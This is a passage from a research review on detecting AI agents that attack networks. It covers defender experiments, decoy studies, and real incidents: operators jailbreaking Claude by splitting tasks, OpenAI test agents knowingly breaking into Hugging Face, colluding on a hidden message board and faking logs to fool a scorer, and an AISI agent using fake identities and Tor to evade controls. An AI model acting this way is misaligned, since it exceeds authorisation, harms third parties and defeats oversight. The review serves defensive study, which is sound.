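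An agent inside an organisation can also learn much about its surroundings. In April 2026, UK AISI reported running the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox (an isolated environment) on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. An outsider would have had to search for those facts. It is harder for an agent to learn how closely the defenders are watching. The two alerting systems reacted differently to the same behaviour, and an agent using a researcher's account could not normally see which one was running.

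In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on a large research university's live network. Ten security professionals and several agents looked for flaws among about 8,000 machines, using university-issued accounts with a student's permissions. The Stanford-led team scored participants on how serious the flaws were and how hard they were to find and exploit. The team's own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It reported 11 flaws, nine valid. ARTEMIS could investigate several machines at once, while one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

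ARTEMIS missed some flaws that the professionals found. When the researchers gave it hints about four of them, it found each at least once, so it seems to have had the skill to exploit them but not to recognise them without hints.

The university's IT staff knew about the study and approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have blocked, so the ranking does not measure who could have found the same flaws unnoticed. The university's normal defences did flag some of the testing, but the professionals may have triggered as many flags as the agents did.

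### AI defenders against AI attackers

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues ran the same attacks with and without an AI defender. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and had to discover the network from its entry point. The defender started with the network's layout, administrator passwords and access to the monitoring system. The defender used either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model from Alias Robotics, the company that led the study.

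The researchers first used two simulated networks, with 6 and 30 machines, and gave the attacker an hour to capture a target on each machine. They then used two professional training ranges, one representing a company with about 20 machines and the other a military exercise with about 15 machines in two organisations. On these ranges, the defender had a 30-minute head start, and each defender model had one run per range.

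| Network | Defender | What the attacker took |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | none | 6 of 6 targets |
| | on one machine | 4 of 6 |
| | covering every machine | none |
| 30 machines | none | 20 of 30 targets |
| | on one machine | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| | covering every machine | none |
| Company | none | 11 of 13 machines in 4 hours (best run) |
| | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 in 12 hours |
| | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 in 5 hours |
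| Military exercise | none | 16 machines in about 48 hours |
| | Opus 4.6 | none in 7 hours |
| | alias2-mini | none in 5 hours |

According to the paper's abstract, defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55 per cent. That range excludes the weaker defenders, one of which let the attacker take 85 per cent of the machines it had discovered.

Defending a single machine made little difference, because the attacker could go through a similar one nearby. Defenders that covered every machine stopped the attack completely, in one case for $1.31. But they mainly did this by blocking most connections before the attacker had made any progress, which made the servers unreachable. A company whose staff need those servers could not keep that up for long.

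The results from the military exercise are also less impressive than they look. With no defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions, but the researchers ended the defended runs after seven and five hours because the attacker had stopped making progress. The Opus 4.6 defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The alias2-mini defender never detected it, and put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the ones under attack. Strong passwords and other protections already in place kept the attacker out. With no defender, an attacker did take three machines in a session of about four hours, so the Opus 4.6 defender probably helped somewhat.

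On the company network, the Opus 4.6 defender tripled the time the attacker needed. It changed the passwords for all the accounts on the main login system, so any that the attacker had already collected stopped working. But it left the factory password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there, found a new administrator password in detailed records of the defender's own work, and used it to take over the login system.

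In another run, both agents had access to the same machine, and the attacker read the defender's instructions. These included administrator passwords for every protected machine, which the attacker used to bypass the defences entirely. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines. This unplanned leak shows how much the defender's advantage depended on the attacker's lack of information.

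### How quickly the defenders noticed

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) did 20 more runs on the same two training ranges. Opus 4.6 was again the attacker, this time imitating one of five well-known state-backed hacking groups. Each imitation faced each defender model once on each range, for about five and a half hours. Every run had a defender with a 30-minute head start, so the only runs without a defender are in the earlier study.

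| Range | Defender | Runs in which it noticed the attacker | Time until it noticed | Machines lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 4 of 5 | 21 minutes to 2 hours | 2 to 8 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 3 of 5 | 8 minutes to 2 hours | 6 to 12 |
| Military exercise | Opus 4.6 | 5 of 5 | 10 to 90 minutes | 0 |
| Military exercise | alias2-mini | 1 of 2 measured | 16 minutes | 0 to 2 |

The defenders noticed the attacker in 13 of the 17 runs with a usable measurement, after a median of 30 minutes. Three attackers went undetected according to the paper's text, but four according to its table. Scanning and repeated failed logins were the most common triggers for detection.

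Noticing the attacker early did not decide the outcome. The defender that noticed fastest, after eight minutes, still lost all 12 machines, including its own. In another run, the attacker took over the company's whole login system in 84 minutes and the defender never noticed. On the military range, a defender that took 90 minutes to notice the attacker lost nothing.

Balassone and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' layout. The attacker compromised the company network, which had few internal barriers, in all ten runs. The military network, which was divided into zones, held in all ten runs, apart from two machines that one attacker took after the defender's session had ended. But the company network also had many default passwords, while the military network had strong ones. Two networks are too few to separate the effect of layout from that of passwords.

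Changing the preset passwords on its security tools before the attack helped a defender more than anything else it did, including noticing the attacker quickly. The change withheld information from the attacker, which can infer a factory password but not a random replacement. Wherever the defender left the preset passwords in place, the attacker turned those tools against it.

Thirty minutes is hardly comparable to the 14 days (about 670 times as long) that human intruders typically went unnoticed in Mandiant's 2025 investigations. The AI defenders were on guard from the start and had few other tasks. The ranges also presumably had no employees doing ordinary work, so a much larger share of the unusual activity was hostile than in Axelsson's office. Defenders at a real company would have far more false alarms to sort through and would probably take longer.

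False alarms would also make automatic responses riskier. One defender in these runs caused five incidents on its own network by making overly aggressive changes, and others locked themselves out. In a company with a thousand false alerts a day, a defender this quick to act would often act against staff.

### Why the agents were noisy

These results support the view that AI agents are too noisy for covert attacks. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told their attacker to be stealthy, but it still scanned and guessed passwords so heavily that the defender received thousands of alerts. They think their results probably overstate how well the defenders would detect a stealthier attacker. Balassone and colleagues saw none of the usual evasion methods in 20 runs, although some of the groups the agents imitated are known for using them.

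People often reply that agents are noisy only because nobody has penalised them for it. On AISI's ranges without defenders, for example, a quiet agent would score no better than a noisy one that got equally far. Agents trained under similar conditions would have no reason to learn stealth, and telling them to be stealthy may not override what they learned.

One defended run gives this reply some support. On the military range, the attacker tried several ways around the defences after the Opus 4.6 defender blocked it. So it adapted to a penalty, but only after the defender caught it, and all its attempts failed. Training with penalties could teach an agent to be careful earlier. Greater attacking skill alone does not seem to be enough, judging by Irregular's evasion tests. None of these studies tried training with penalties, so the reply is plausible but untested.

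Agents may also be noisy because they do not recognise a defence when they meet one. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tested whether agents could keep access to a machine, using the same 128 tasks with the system's built-in security controls on and off. These controls block forbidden actions automatically, with nobody watching. Turning them on lowered the agents' success rates by 13.3 to 29.7 percentage points, to between 5.5 and 13.3 per cent. The agents often mistook a blocked action for an ordinary fault and got stuck in trial and error. More capable agents might well learn to tell the two apart, because this depends on interpreting information they already have.

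Some of the noise also comes from missing information. An agent that lacks a password and has no other way in can only guess. On the company range, the attacker got in with preset and reused passwords when there was no defender, but after a defender changed the passwords, it made more than 6,000 failed login attempts. On the military range, one attacker made more than 80,000 guesses without taking over any machine. An agent trained to be quiet would have to give up most of this guessing and would still lack the password.

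A stronger attacker would probably waste fewer attempts. Opus 4.6 is much less capable than the models that AISI later saw solve Zero Energy, where no defender was responding, and neither study with AI defenders tested those newer models. But even a very capable agent trying to avoid detection would need to know which actions would look suspicious on that particular network.

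## How were real intrusions by AI agents noticed?

In a real intrusion, unlike in an experiment, someone has to discover that an AI agent is attacking. Since 2025, investigators have published detailed accounts of a few real cases. In some of these cases, they could read the agents' reasoning and compare what an agent believed with what was true.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group it calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, but achieved only a handful of confirmed intrusions. People chose the targets, which included technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. They also approved the main steps, such as starting an attack or using stolen credentials, while agents did the rest of the work. In one example,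 the agents worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

The agents started with a target and had to find out what its systems contained. In one successful intrusion, they mapped the internal network and picked out the valuable databases without human guidance. They tried stolen credentials to learn which services each one opened, as a human intruder would.

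Claude's training makes it likely to refuse to carry out an attack, so the operators misled the agents. They claimed to work for legitimate security companies, described the attack as defensive testing, and split it into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. The agents' lack of information helped the attackers here, because an agent that had seen the whole plan would have been more likely to refuse.

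Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. For example, it reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check every result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic gives no error rate, so it is unclear how many intrusions failed because of these mistakes.

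Anthropic noticed the campaign through sustained activity on its own service. At the campaign's peak, the agents made several requests a second, which no human team could do by hand. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the affected organisations. It does not report whether any of these organisations had already noticed an intruder, or how long each intrusion lasted. The group seems to have passed its access to other teams for continued spying, so some intrusions may have continued after the activity Anthropic could see had ended.

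The case is weak evidence about how easily defenders can detect AI agents on their networks, because the company that noticed the attack was the model's supplier. Attackers who run a downloadable model on their own computers have no such supplier watching them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym when some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 per cent of these agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and most of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking.

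Each agent started with a description of one flaw and access to a program that contained it. To pass, it had to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. It had no direct internet access, but it could install software from an internal package store that all the agents shared.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Agents that got stuck on these looked for other ways to pass, and some found they could leave each other notes in the package store. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93 per cent were among the 198.

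OpenAI let two members of the research group METR and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about their test. This was a sensible guess because many AI researchers store their datasets there, and the agents did eventually download private test data. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as looking for solutions to the test, but METR found that most of them were more interested in how the automated scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scorer and 89 wanted solutions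 or records of earlier attempts. Most wanted both. An AI system classified the agents' motives, without a detailed human check.

The agents inferred where to look, but they still needed a way in. On 10 July, one of them happened to find 14 working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed in a public dataset. The agents could not have worked these out by reasoning. The one that found them posted them for the others, so hundreds of agents could use them.

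Like AISI's agents in Zero Energy, they then explored Hugging Face's systems by experiment. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on a single worker to controlling several groups of machines. The network was new to them, but that did not slow them down for long.

### What the agents got wrong

METR believes that the agents could have got a perfect score without the attack, by submitting the flags they had. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out from public information how the test generated its flags, and one of them confirmed that the method gave the right answer. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag. They expected it to disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI had not set up any such check.

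A careful person who had read the same paper might have made the same mistake. OpenAI could have configured the scorer either way, and the agents could not tell which from what they had read. They could not watch the scorer run, because it started only after an agent had finished. Some agents tried to observe it by leaving behind programs that would report to the other agents, but the most successful program revealed only the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

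Hundreds of agents lacked one fact about how OpenAI had set up its test, so they reasoned about the scorer for days without discovering that the check did not exist.

The agents also made smaller mistakes. Some thought that Hugging Face might be running the programs they had been told to attack, but the agents sent to look found no connection. Another agent noticed two waves of machine resets, predicted a third, and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but the third wave came much later than predicted.

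The agents also misread the defenders' response. When Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, one agent received an error message, decided the service was probably overloaded, and chose to wait. Agents in *CyberPersistBench* made a similar mistake. An intruder that does not realise it has been caught may keep trying, which gives the defenders more evidence.

The agents knew they did not have permission. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one of them reasoned. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, but more than 90 per cent of those active on the message board at the time joined in.

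METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. The model sometimes made errors, including reporting nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The individual stories are therefore less certain than the finding about the scorer, which concerns OpenAI's own set-up and could be checked by OpenAI before publication.

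### The delay before anyone responded

Hugging Face, whose systems the agents entered, and OpenAI, whose systems they came from, could both have noticed the attack. OpenAI had warnings earlier than Hugging Face did.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note for other agents in OpenAI's package store |
| 27 June | An alert about network scanning leads OpenAI's responders to the test, which they allow to continue |
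| 4–6 July | The agents overload the package store, and OpenAI finds that they have taken it over and rebuilds it |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents first extract internal data from Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |

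According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company noticed the intrusion through a system in which language models sort through security records to separate real signals from everyday noise. The system revealed the intrusion by connecting several signals. This is a real example of AI helping with the false-alarm problem that Axelsson described.

The agents first extracted data at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and the last action that Hugging Face reconstructed was at 14:14 on Monday, almost 58 hours later. This fits the "roughly two and a half days" in the company's technical timeline, as quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

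Hugging Face could not immediately get rid of the agents once it had noticed them. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, they changed routes and rebuilt their access whenever the defenders closed one path. Hugging Face was also lucky that many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators. METR does not know why, but thinks something outside the agents' control ended their runs. The attack had therefore lost much of its force a day before Hugging Face shut the agents out.

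Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* shows that 7,677 of them, or 44 per cent, took place on the Saturday. The total includes 3,779 actions from 9 July, when the agents were still outside Hugging Face and setting up a base on another company's service. The investigators recovered the actions from the agents' own logs there, which defenders do not usually get to see, so the total is not a count of signals that the defenders missed.

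OpenAI's responders had investigated the agents' behaviour two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. On 27 June, they traced an alert about scanning to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. They may have been reassured because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers.

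After the outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that somebody had gained administrator access to the package store. It rebuilt the store and removed the credentials the agents had shared. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the agents' communication was. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Responders began the shutdown at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. One agent solved its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began.

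In its first public account, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. The later technical report shows that the alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, which nobody had yet connected with Hugging Face. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion almost by accident. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this as the moment when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Nine days had passed since the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face, which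 had by then contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

The agents' unauthorised activity inside OpenAI lasted much longer than their attack on Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July came 68 days after the first note on 12 May, almost five times the median dwell time in Mandiant's investigations of human intruders. OpenAI interrupted the activity in early July but did not end it. Like the North Korean IT workers, the agents began with legitimate access.

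### AISI's own agents

A week after OpenAI made the connection, AISI discovered that agents in one of its tests had been targeting strangers. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the misuse filters, so it could measure the models' capabilities.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

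Most of the actions were part of one Mythos 5 agent's attempt to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code.

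A mistake in AISI's instructions made some of the agents believe that the challenge had no solution within the intended limits. But others had the information they needed and still went outside those limits, so the false belief is only part of the explanation. AISI can't yet tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and the evidence so far is mixed.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. An agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the website that hosted the project. AISI's staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

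The response was fast, but the behaviour had begun up to three days earlier. AISI had general security monitoring but nothing designed to watch the test as it ran. The fake identities and messages to strangers had not raised an alarm, perhaps because visits to GitHub are ordinary traffic for a research institute. Tor traffic is presumably unusual there, so the alert about it was strong evidence that something was wrong, much like an alert from a decoy.

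The agent got around one control but triggered another. It could have guessed from general knowledge that security teams watch for Tor, so better judgement might have helped it avoid detection. However, it couldn't have worked out by reasoning whether anybody at AISI was monitoring that machine.

### Storm-0940 and ARTEX

In October 2026, Microsoft reported that a group aligned with the Chinese government, which it calls Storm-0940, was using an AI agent system called ARTEX. A Chinese developer had published ARTEX in July as a free tool for penetration testing. The group took over the identities of several cloud applications belonging to ConnectWise, which makes IT management software. It then used ARTEX to reach the Microsoft 365 accounts of more than 2,250 organisations, making 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute (IntelFusions, *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach*, 2026).

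In several attacks, the attackers gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports Microsoft's statement that most of the targeting failed. The ConnectWise identities gave the agents an initial advantage that they could not have gained by reasoning.

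The agents had less information when they attacked other software companies. The security company Wiz found that they began by reading whatever code and documentation the target's web applications exposed, then repeatedly looked for ways to bypass the login. Their methods were so consistent that Wiz could use them to trace the campaign across the software industry, according to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026).

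If the group had spread its 2,900 attempts a minute evenly over 2,250 organisations, each would have received only about one a minute, which could look like the work of a badly configured program. Microsoft runs the login service for all of them, so it was much better placed to see the whole pattern. Anthropic was similarly better placed than GTG-1002's targets to see the whole pattern of those attacks.

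A group that attacks thousands of organisations can be noticed by most of them and still succeed against some, so stealth matters less to it than to a spy with one target. Other attackers also seem to find this approach useful. By late November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) had linked the tool to at least five more groups, which used it to speed up work they already did.

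### Missing information, poor judgement or indifference

The table compares the cases in which investigators have explained what exposed the agents. The activity inside OpenAI is listed as a separate case because different people noticed it for different reasons.

| Case | What the agents got wrong | Duration | First to notice | What exposed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | The purpose of the work; which credentials worked | Not published | Anthropic | Sustained, very fast use of Claude |
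| Hugging Face | How the test was scored | About 2.5 days | Hugging Face | Several signals that an AI system connected |
| Inside OpenAI | How the test was scored | About 10 weeks, with an interruption | OpenAI | Scanning, an outage and unusual account activity |
| AISI | In some runs, whether the task was solvable within its limits | Up to 3 days | AISI | Traffic through Tor |

Missing information explains why the agents attacked Hugging Face much better than it explains how they were caught. If they had known how OpenAI scored the test, they would have had no reason to attack. But once they did, the volume and strangeness of their activity exposed them, and knowing how the test was scored would not have hidden that activity.

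In some cases, agents were noticed partly because of poor judgement. The agents at OpenAI overloaded the package store they all relied on, which brought in the investigators. They could have foreseen that without knowing more about the network. More thinking did not necessarily help, because OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. On a task with no solution, extra thinking seems to have made the agents more conspicuous.

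The agents' indifference to being seen best explains much of what happened at Hugging Face. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, is based on more than 500 files that the agents left in public repositories. Nobody had asked the agents to avoid Hugging Face's security team, and they had little reason to think that being noticed by it would affect their scores.

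At least a fifth of the agents that METR studied were interested in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent managed to fake some entries. In every case METR saw, they were trying to fool an automated scorer, which did not exist, rather than a person. They put a great deal of effort into this and much less into hiding from the people who could stop them.

This suggests that the agents could have been stealthier if they had tried harder, but it is hard to say how much. The faked entries were small, obvious tests, and METR saw no agent succeed in erasing what it had already done. The agents at Hugging Face did take some precautions. One gave a malicious code change a harmless-looking description, and another encrypted stolen data before storing it publicly.

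An agent may be detected even if it tries to hide. AISI's agent used fake identities and covered up its earlier activity, but was exposed by traffic that it apparently did not expect anyone to question.

### Intrusions nobody noticed

These cases are known because somebody noticed them. If other agents escaped notice, the known cases make AI agents look easier to detect than they are.

Some intrusions may be missing from the record because the victims never noticed them. While reviewing its records after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI discovered that its models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, and into a few more during other tests. In two of the four accounts, the models only read information, which leaves a defender little to notice. OpenAI had to notify the services' owners, so at least some of them probably did not know about the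 intrusions.

OpenAI could find these cases because it had extensive records of its agents' actions and reasoning. AISI is now searching its past tests for similar behaviour. When an outside attacker's agent gets into an organisation's network, the organisation can search only its own logs, and it has to suspect something before it looks.

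## Do decoys mislead AI agents as they mislead people?

An alert from a decoy can prompt an organisation to search its records for an intruder. Decoys can also delay an intruder by getting it to spend time on fake assets, and they can mislead it, for example into believing that a fake database is real or a real one is fake. These effects do not always occur together. For example, an agent may set off an alarm within minutes and still reach its target.

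Defenders originally designed decoys for human intruders, so experiments on people provide a baseline for judging how well decoys work on AI agents.

### How people react to decoys

*Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes a case study by US government researchers in which a three-person red team attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart. The first time, the team did not know that the network contained decoys. Decoys made up 19 per cent of the machines but drew 83 per cent of the team's exploits, because the team went for the machines that looked most vulnerable. When the exploits failed, the team members blamed their typing or their tools.

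Before the second exercise, the researchers told the team about the decoys. This made the team more cautious but no better at telling decoys from real machines. Before the third exercise, the researchers said there were decoys when there were none. The team confidently labelled some real machines as fakes and never worked out that every machine was real.

Before the fourth exercise, the researchers gave the testers the decoy product's user guide. The testers still found the decoys hard to identify, but they now knew what would raise an alert and avoided detection, though they had to use slower, older methods. Information about the product helped them more than skill had.

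A case study of three people had no control group, so the researchers followed it with a much larger experiment, the Tularosa study. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed the results in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*. Each of 139 professional red-teamers spent a day attacking their own copy of a simulated network, and the analysis covers 123 of them. The researchers randomly assigned the red-teamers to four groups. Every copy of the network had 50 real machines, and the copies for two of the groups also had 50 decoys. In the instructions, the researchers told one group with decoys and one without that there might be deception on the network.

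| Group | Successful exploits reported (average) | Detected attempts to use one well-known flaw on real machines (average) |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Decoys hindered the red-teamers, and decoys combined with a warning had the greatest effect overall. The warning alone had no statistically significant effect, although some people in that group blamed their failures on decoys that did not exist. Participants who read the warning also took longer to target their first real machine (175 minutes versus 129), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

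Every person who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful exploit on a real machine. This is expected when half the machines are decoys. Someone who touched ten machines at random would avoid every decoy only about once in a thousand tries, and a scan of the whole network touches every machine. An AI agent that scanned the same network would also set off the alerts, however intelligent it was.

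The warning did not make participants avoid the decoys. Those who had read it set off their first decoy alert after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those who had not. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think many of the warned participants went looking for the deception. One participant reported that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot." That person was the only one to correctly identify any decoys, and also mistook several real machines for fakes.

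Real intruders would probably be less reckless than the study's participants, who had only a day and faced no defenders or consequences. But the decoys responded only to scans, so better ones might have fooled people for longer.

*Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) measured which baits people find tempting. It showed 47 people up to 174 snapshots of computer systems, such as lists of files or records of web traffic. The participants, who knew that some snapshots contained traps, marked the lines they would attack and the lines they thought were traps. Thirty-five were security professionals, most of whom built security products, and the other 12 took part in hacking competitions.

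Participants marked a trap for attack in 37 per cent of their answers to snapshots with traps, and recognised a trap in 15 per cent. They marked real weaknesses for attack in 44 per cent of cases. When Kahlhofer and colleagues added a trap to a snapshot with a real weakness, participants were on average 22 per cent less likely to mark the weakness. That figure comes from five kinds of trap, and the reduction was statistically significant for two of them.

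### The same questions for AI models

Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai gave the same 174 snapshots to 21 AI models in *Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026). The company's white paper on the study, *Hacking the Hackers*, reports 10,962 answers, or three per model for each snapshot. The models marked a trap for attack 78.5 per cent of the time, about twice the human rate. The least susceptible model did so 61 per cent of the time. The white paper calls the human participants "red-teamers", though most were not.

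These results do not necessarily mean that the models were easier to fool, because they also marked real weaknesses much more often than people did (77.6 per cent against 44). Both results could come partly from the models marking things more readily. People marked something for attack in 44 per cent of the harmless snapshots, but *Hacking the Hackers* gives no such figure for the models, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from poor judgement. The reason does not matter much to a defender who only wants an alarm, because an agent that tries everything will set it off.

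The traps did not significantly distract the models from real weaknesses. Horizon3.ai's explanation is that an AI attacker can pursue the bait and the real target at the same time. But no time limit forced the models to choose between them, and each model answered in one go. hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that the models also had no tools or memory, unlike an agent in a real attack. An agent that has to follow up each lead might still waste time on a decoy.

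### Acting on a suspected trap

In *Hacking the Hackers*, when models mentioned in their reasoning that something might be a trap, they still attacked the trap 73 per cent of the time and avoided it only 20 per cent of the time. Models that mentioned possible traps more often were no better at avoiding traps. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a possible trap in 98 per cent of cases and Llama 4 Maverick in 10 per cent, but they marked traps for attack at similar rates (73 and 68 per cent).

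hrbrmstr says this should not surprise anyone, because the models do not "think" in any way. A simpler explanation is that the test gave them little reason to hold back. Suppose an agent believes a password file is 70 per cent likely to be bait. A real file is worth 100 units to it, and opening any file costs 10. Opening this one then gains 30 − 10 = 20 units on average, so the agent should open it despite its suspicion. If springing a trap also costs 50 units because defenders respond, the average result becomes a loss of 15, and the agent should leave the file alone. In the questionnaire, springing a trap cost the models nothing.

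Some of the gap may also come from how the study decided that a model had recognised a trap. In two of the white paper's four examples of models' reasoning, the model suspects the line it attacks. One model calls its target "an obvious honeypot", and Opus 4.7 calls its target "possibly a honeypot banner, but worth probing". In a third example, Opus 4.8 says that nothing looks like bait. In the fourth, Kimi K2.5 correctly identifies two lines as bait but attacks a third, which is also a trap. If the study counted Kimi's answer as recognising the trap, the 73 per cent includes cases in which a model spotted one trap and missed another.

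The finding still matters to defenders because it shows that an agent can be suspicious and set off alarms anyway. It is weaker evidence that agents would do the same when an alarm could end the attack.

### Detecting an agent

Tests in which agents carry out attacks give better evidence. *Webinar: AI Agents vs. Canaries* (Brucato, 2026) summarises a test by Tracebit, which sells decoys. Ten AI models made 951 attacks on a simulated company's cloud systems. In 95.9 per cent of the attacks that succeeded, a decoy had raised an alert before the agent took control. The median warning came eight minutes before the agent's first critical action.

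A decoy makes an alert more believable, but the defender still has to respond to it. Eight minutes is enough for an automatic response but probably not for a person who is asleep or has other alerts to check. Hugging Face's own AI system flagged the July 2026 intrusion, but the company took about two and a half days to shut the agents out.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested whether an automatic response could be fast enough. When an attacker tried to log in to a decoy, the system cut off the attacker's access to the real service within about 0.3 seconds. The attacker's valid password stopped working for the attacker, while a legitimate program completed all 100 of its requests. This was a single demonstration in a small laboratory network, but it shows that a system can respond to an alert much faster than an agent can take most actions.

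Ghifiardi, an independent researcher, also compared decoys with ordinary security improvements. The target service held protected records and accidentally revealed the key to them on one of its pages. A small AI model attacked it 20 times under each of three conditions.

| Condition | Records stolen | Attacker detected and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Real key exposed | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Page removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
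| Fake key in place of the real one | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the page stopped every theft, so the fake key could not reduce thefts further and only added detection. Without the condition that removed the page but added no fake key, the experiment would have seemed to show that the decoy prevented 20 thefts. Most other studies of decoys lack such a control group, so some of the protection they attribute to decoys might come from other changes.

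Despite this result, decoys could still prevent some attacks. The defender in this test knew about the only weakness and could remove it, but real networks contain weaknesses that their defenders don't know about, like the misconfiguration that AISI's agents discovered on its research platform. If a fake key revealed an intruder, the defenders could stop it before it reached one of these weaknesses.

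The position of a decoy also matters. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi left the real key exposed and put decoys elsewhere on the service. A somewhat larger model found the real key and stole the records in six requests, without touching a decoy. An agent that already has a way to its goal does not need to explore, so it meets few decoys. This explanation is convincing, although the trial included only one attempt in each of two versions of the set-up.

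AI could also weaken the main advantage of decoys, which is that innocent users have no reason to touch them. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate AI agent had the correct key in its instructions but chose the fake one it found and lost its access. If a company's own agents carried out 10,000 tasks a day and touched a decoy in one of every 2,000, they would cause five false alarms a day, which could easily outnumber real intrusions. Defenders could still check that many alerts, but they could no longer assume that each one was an attack.

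### Delaying an agent

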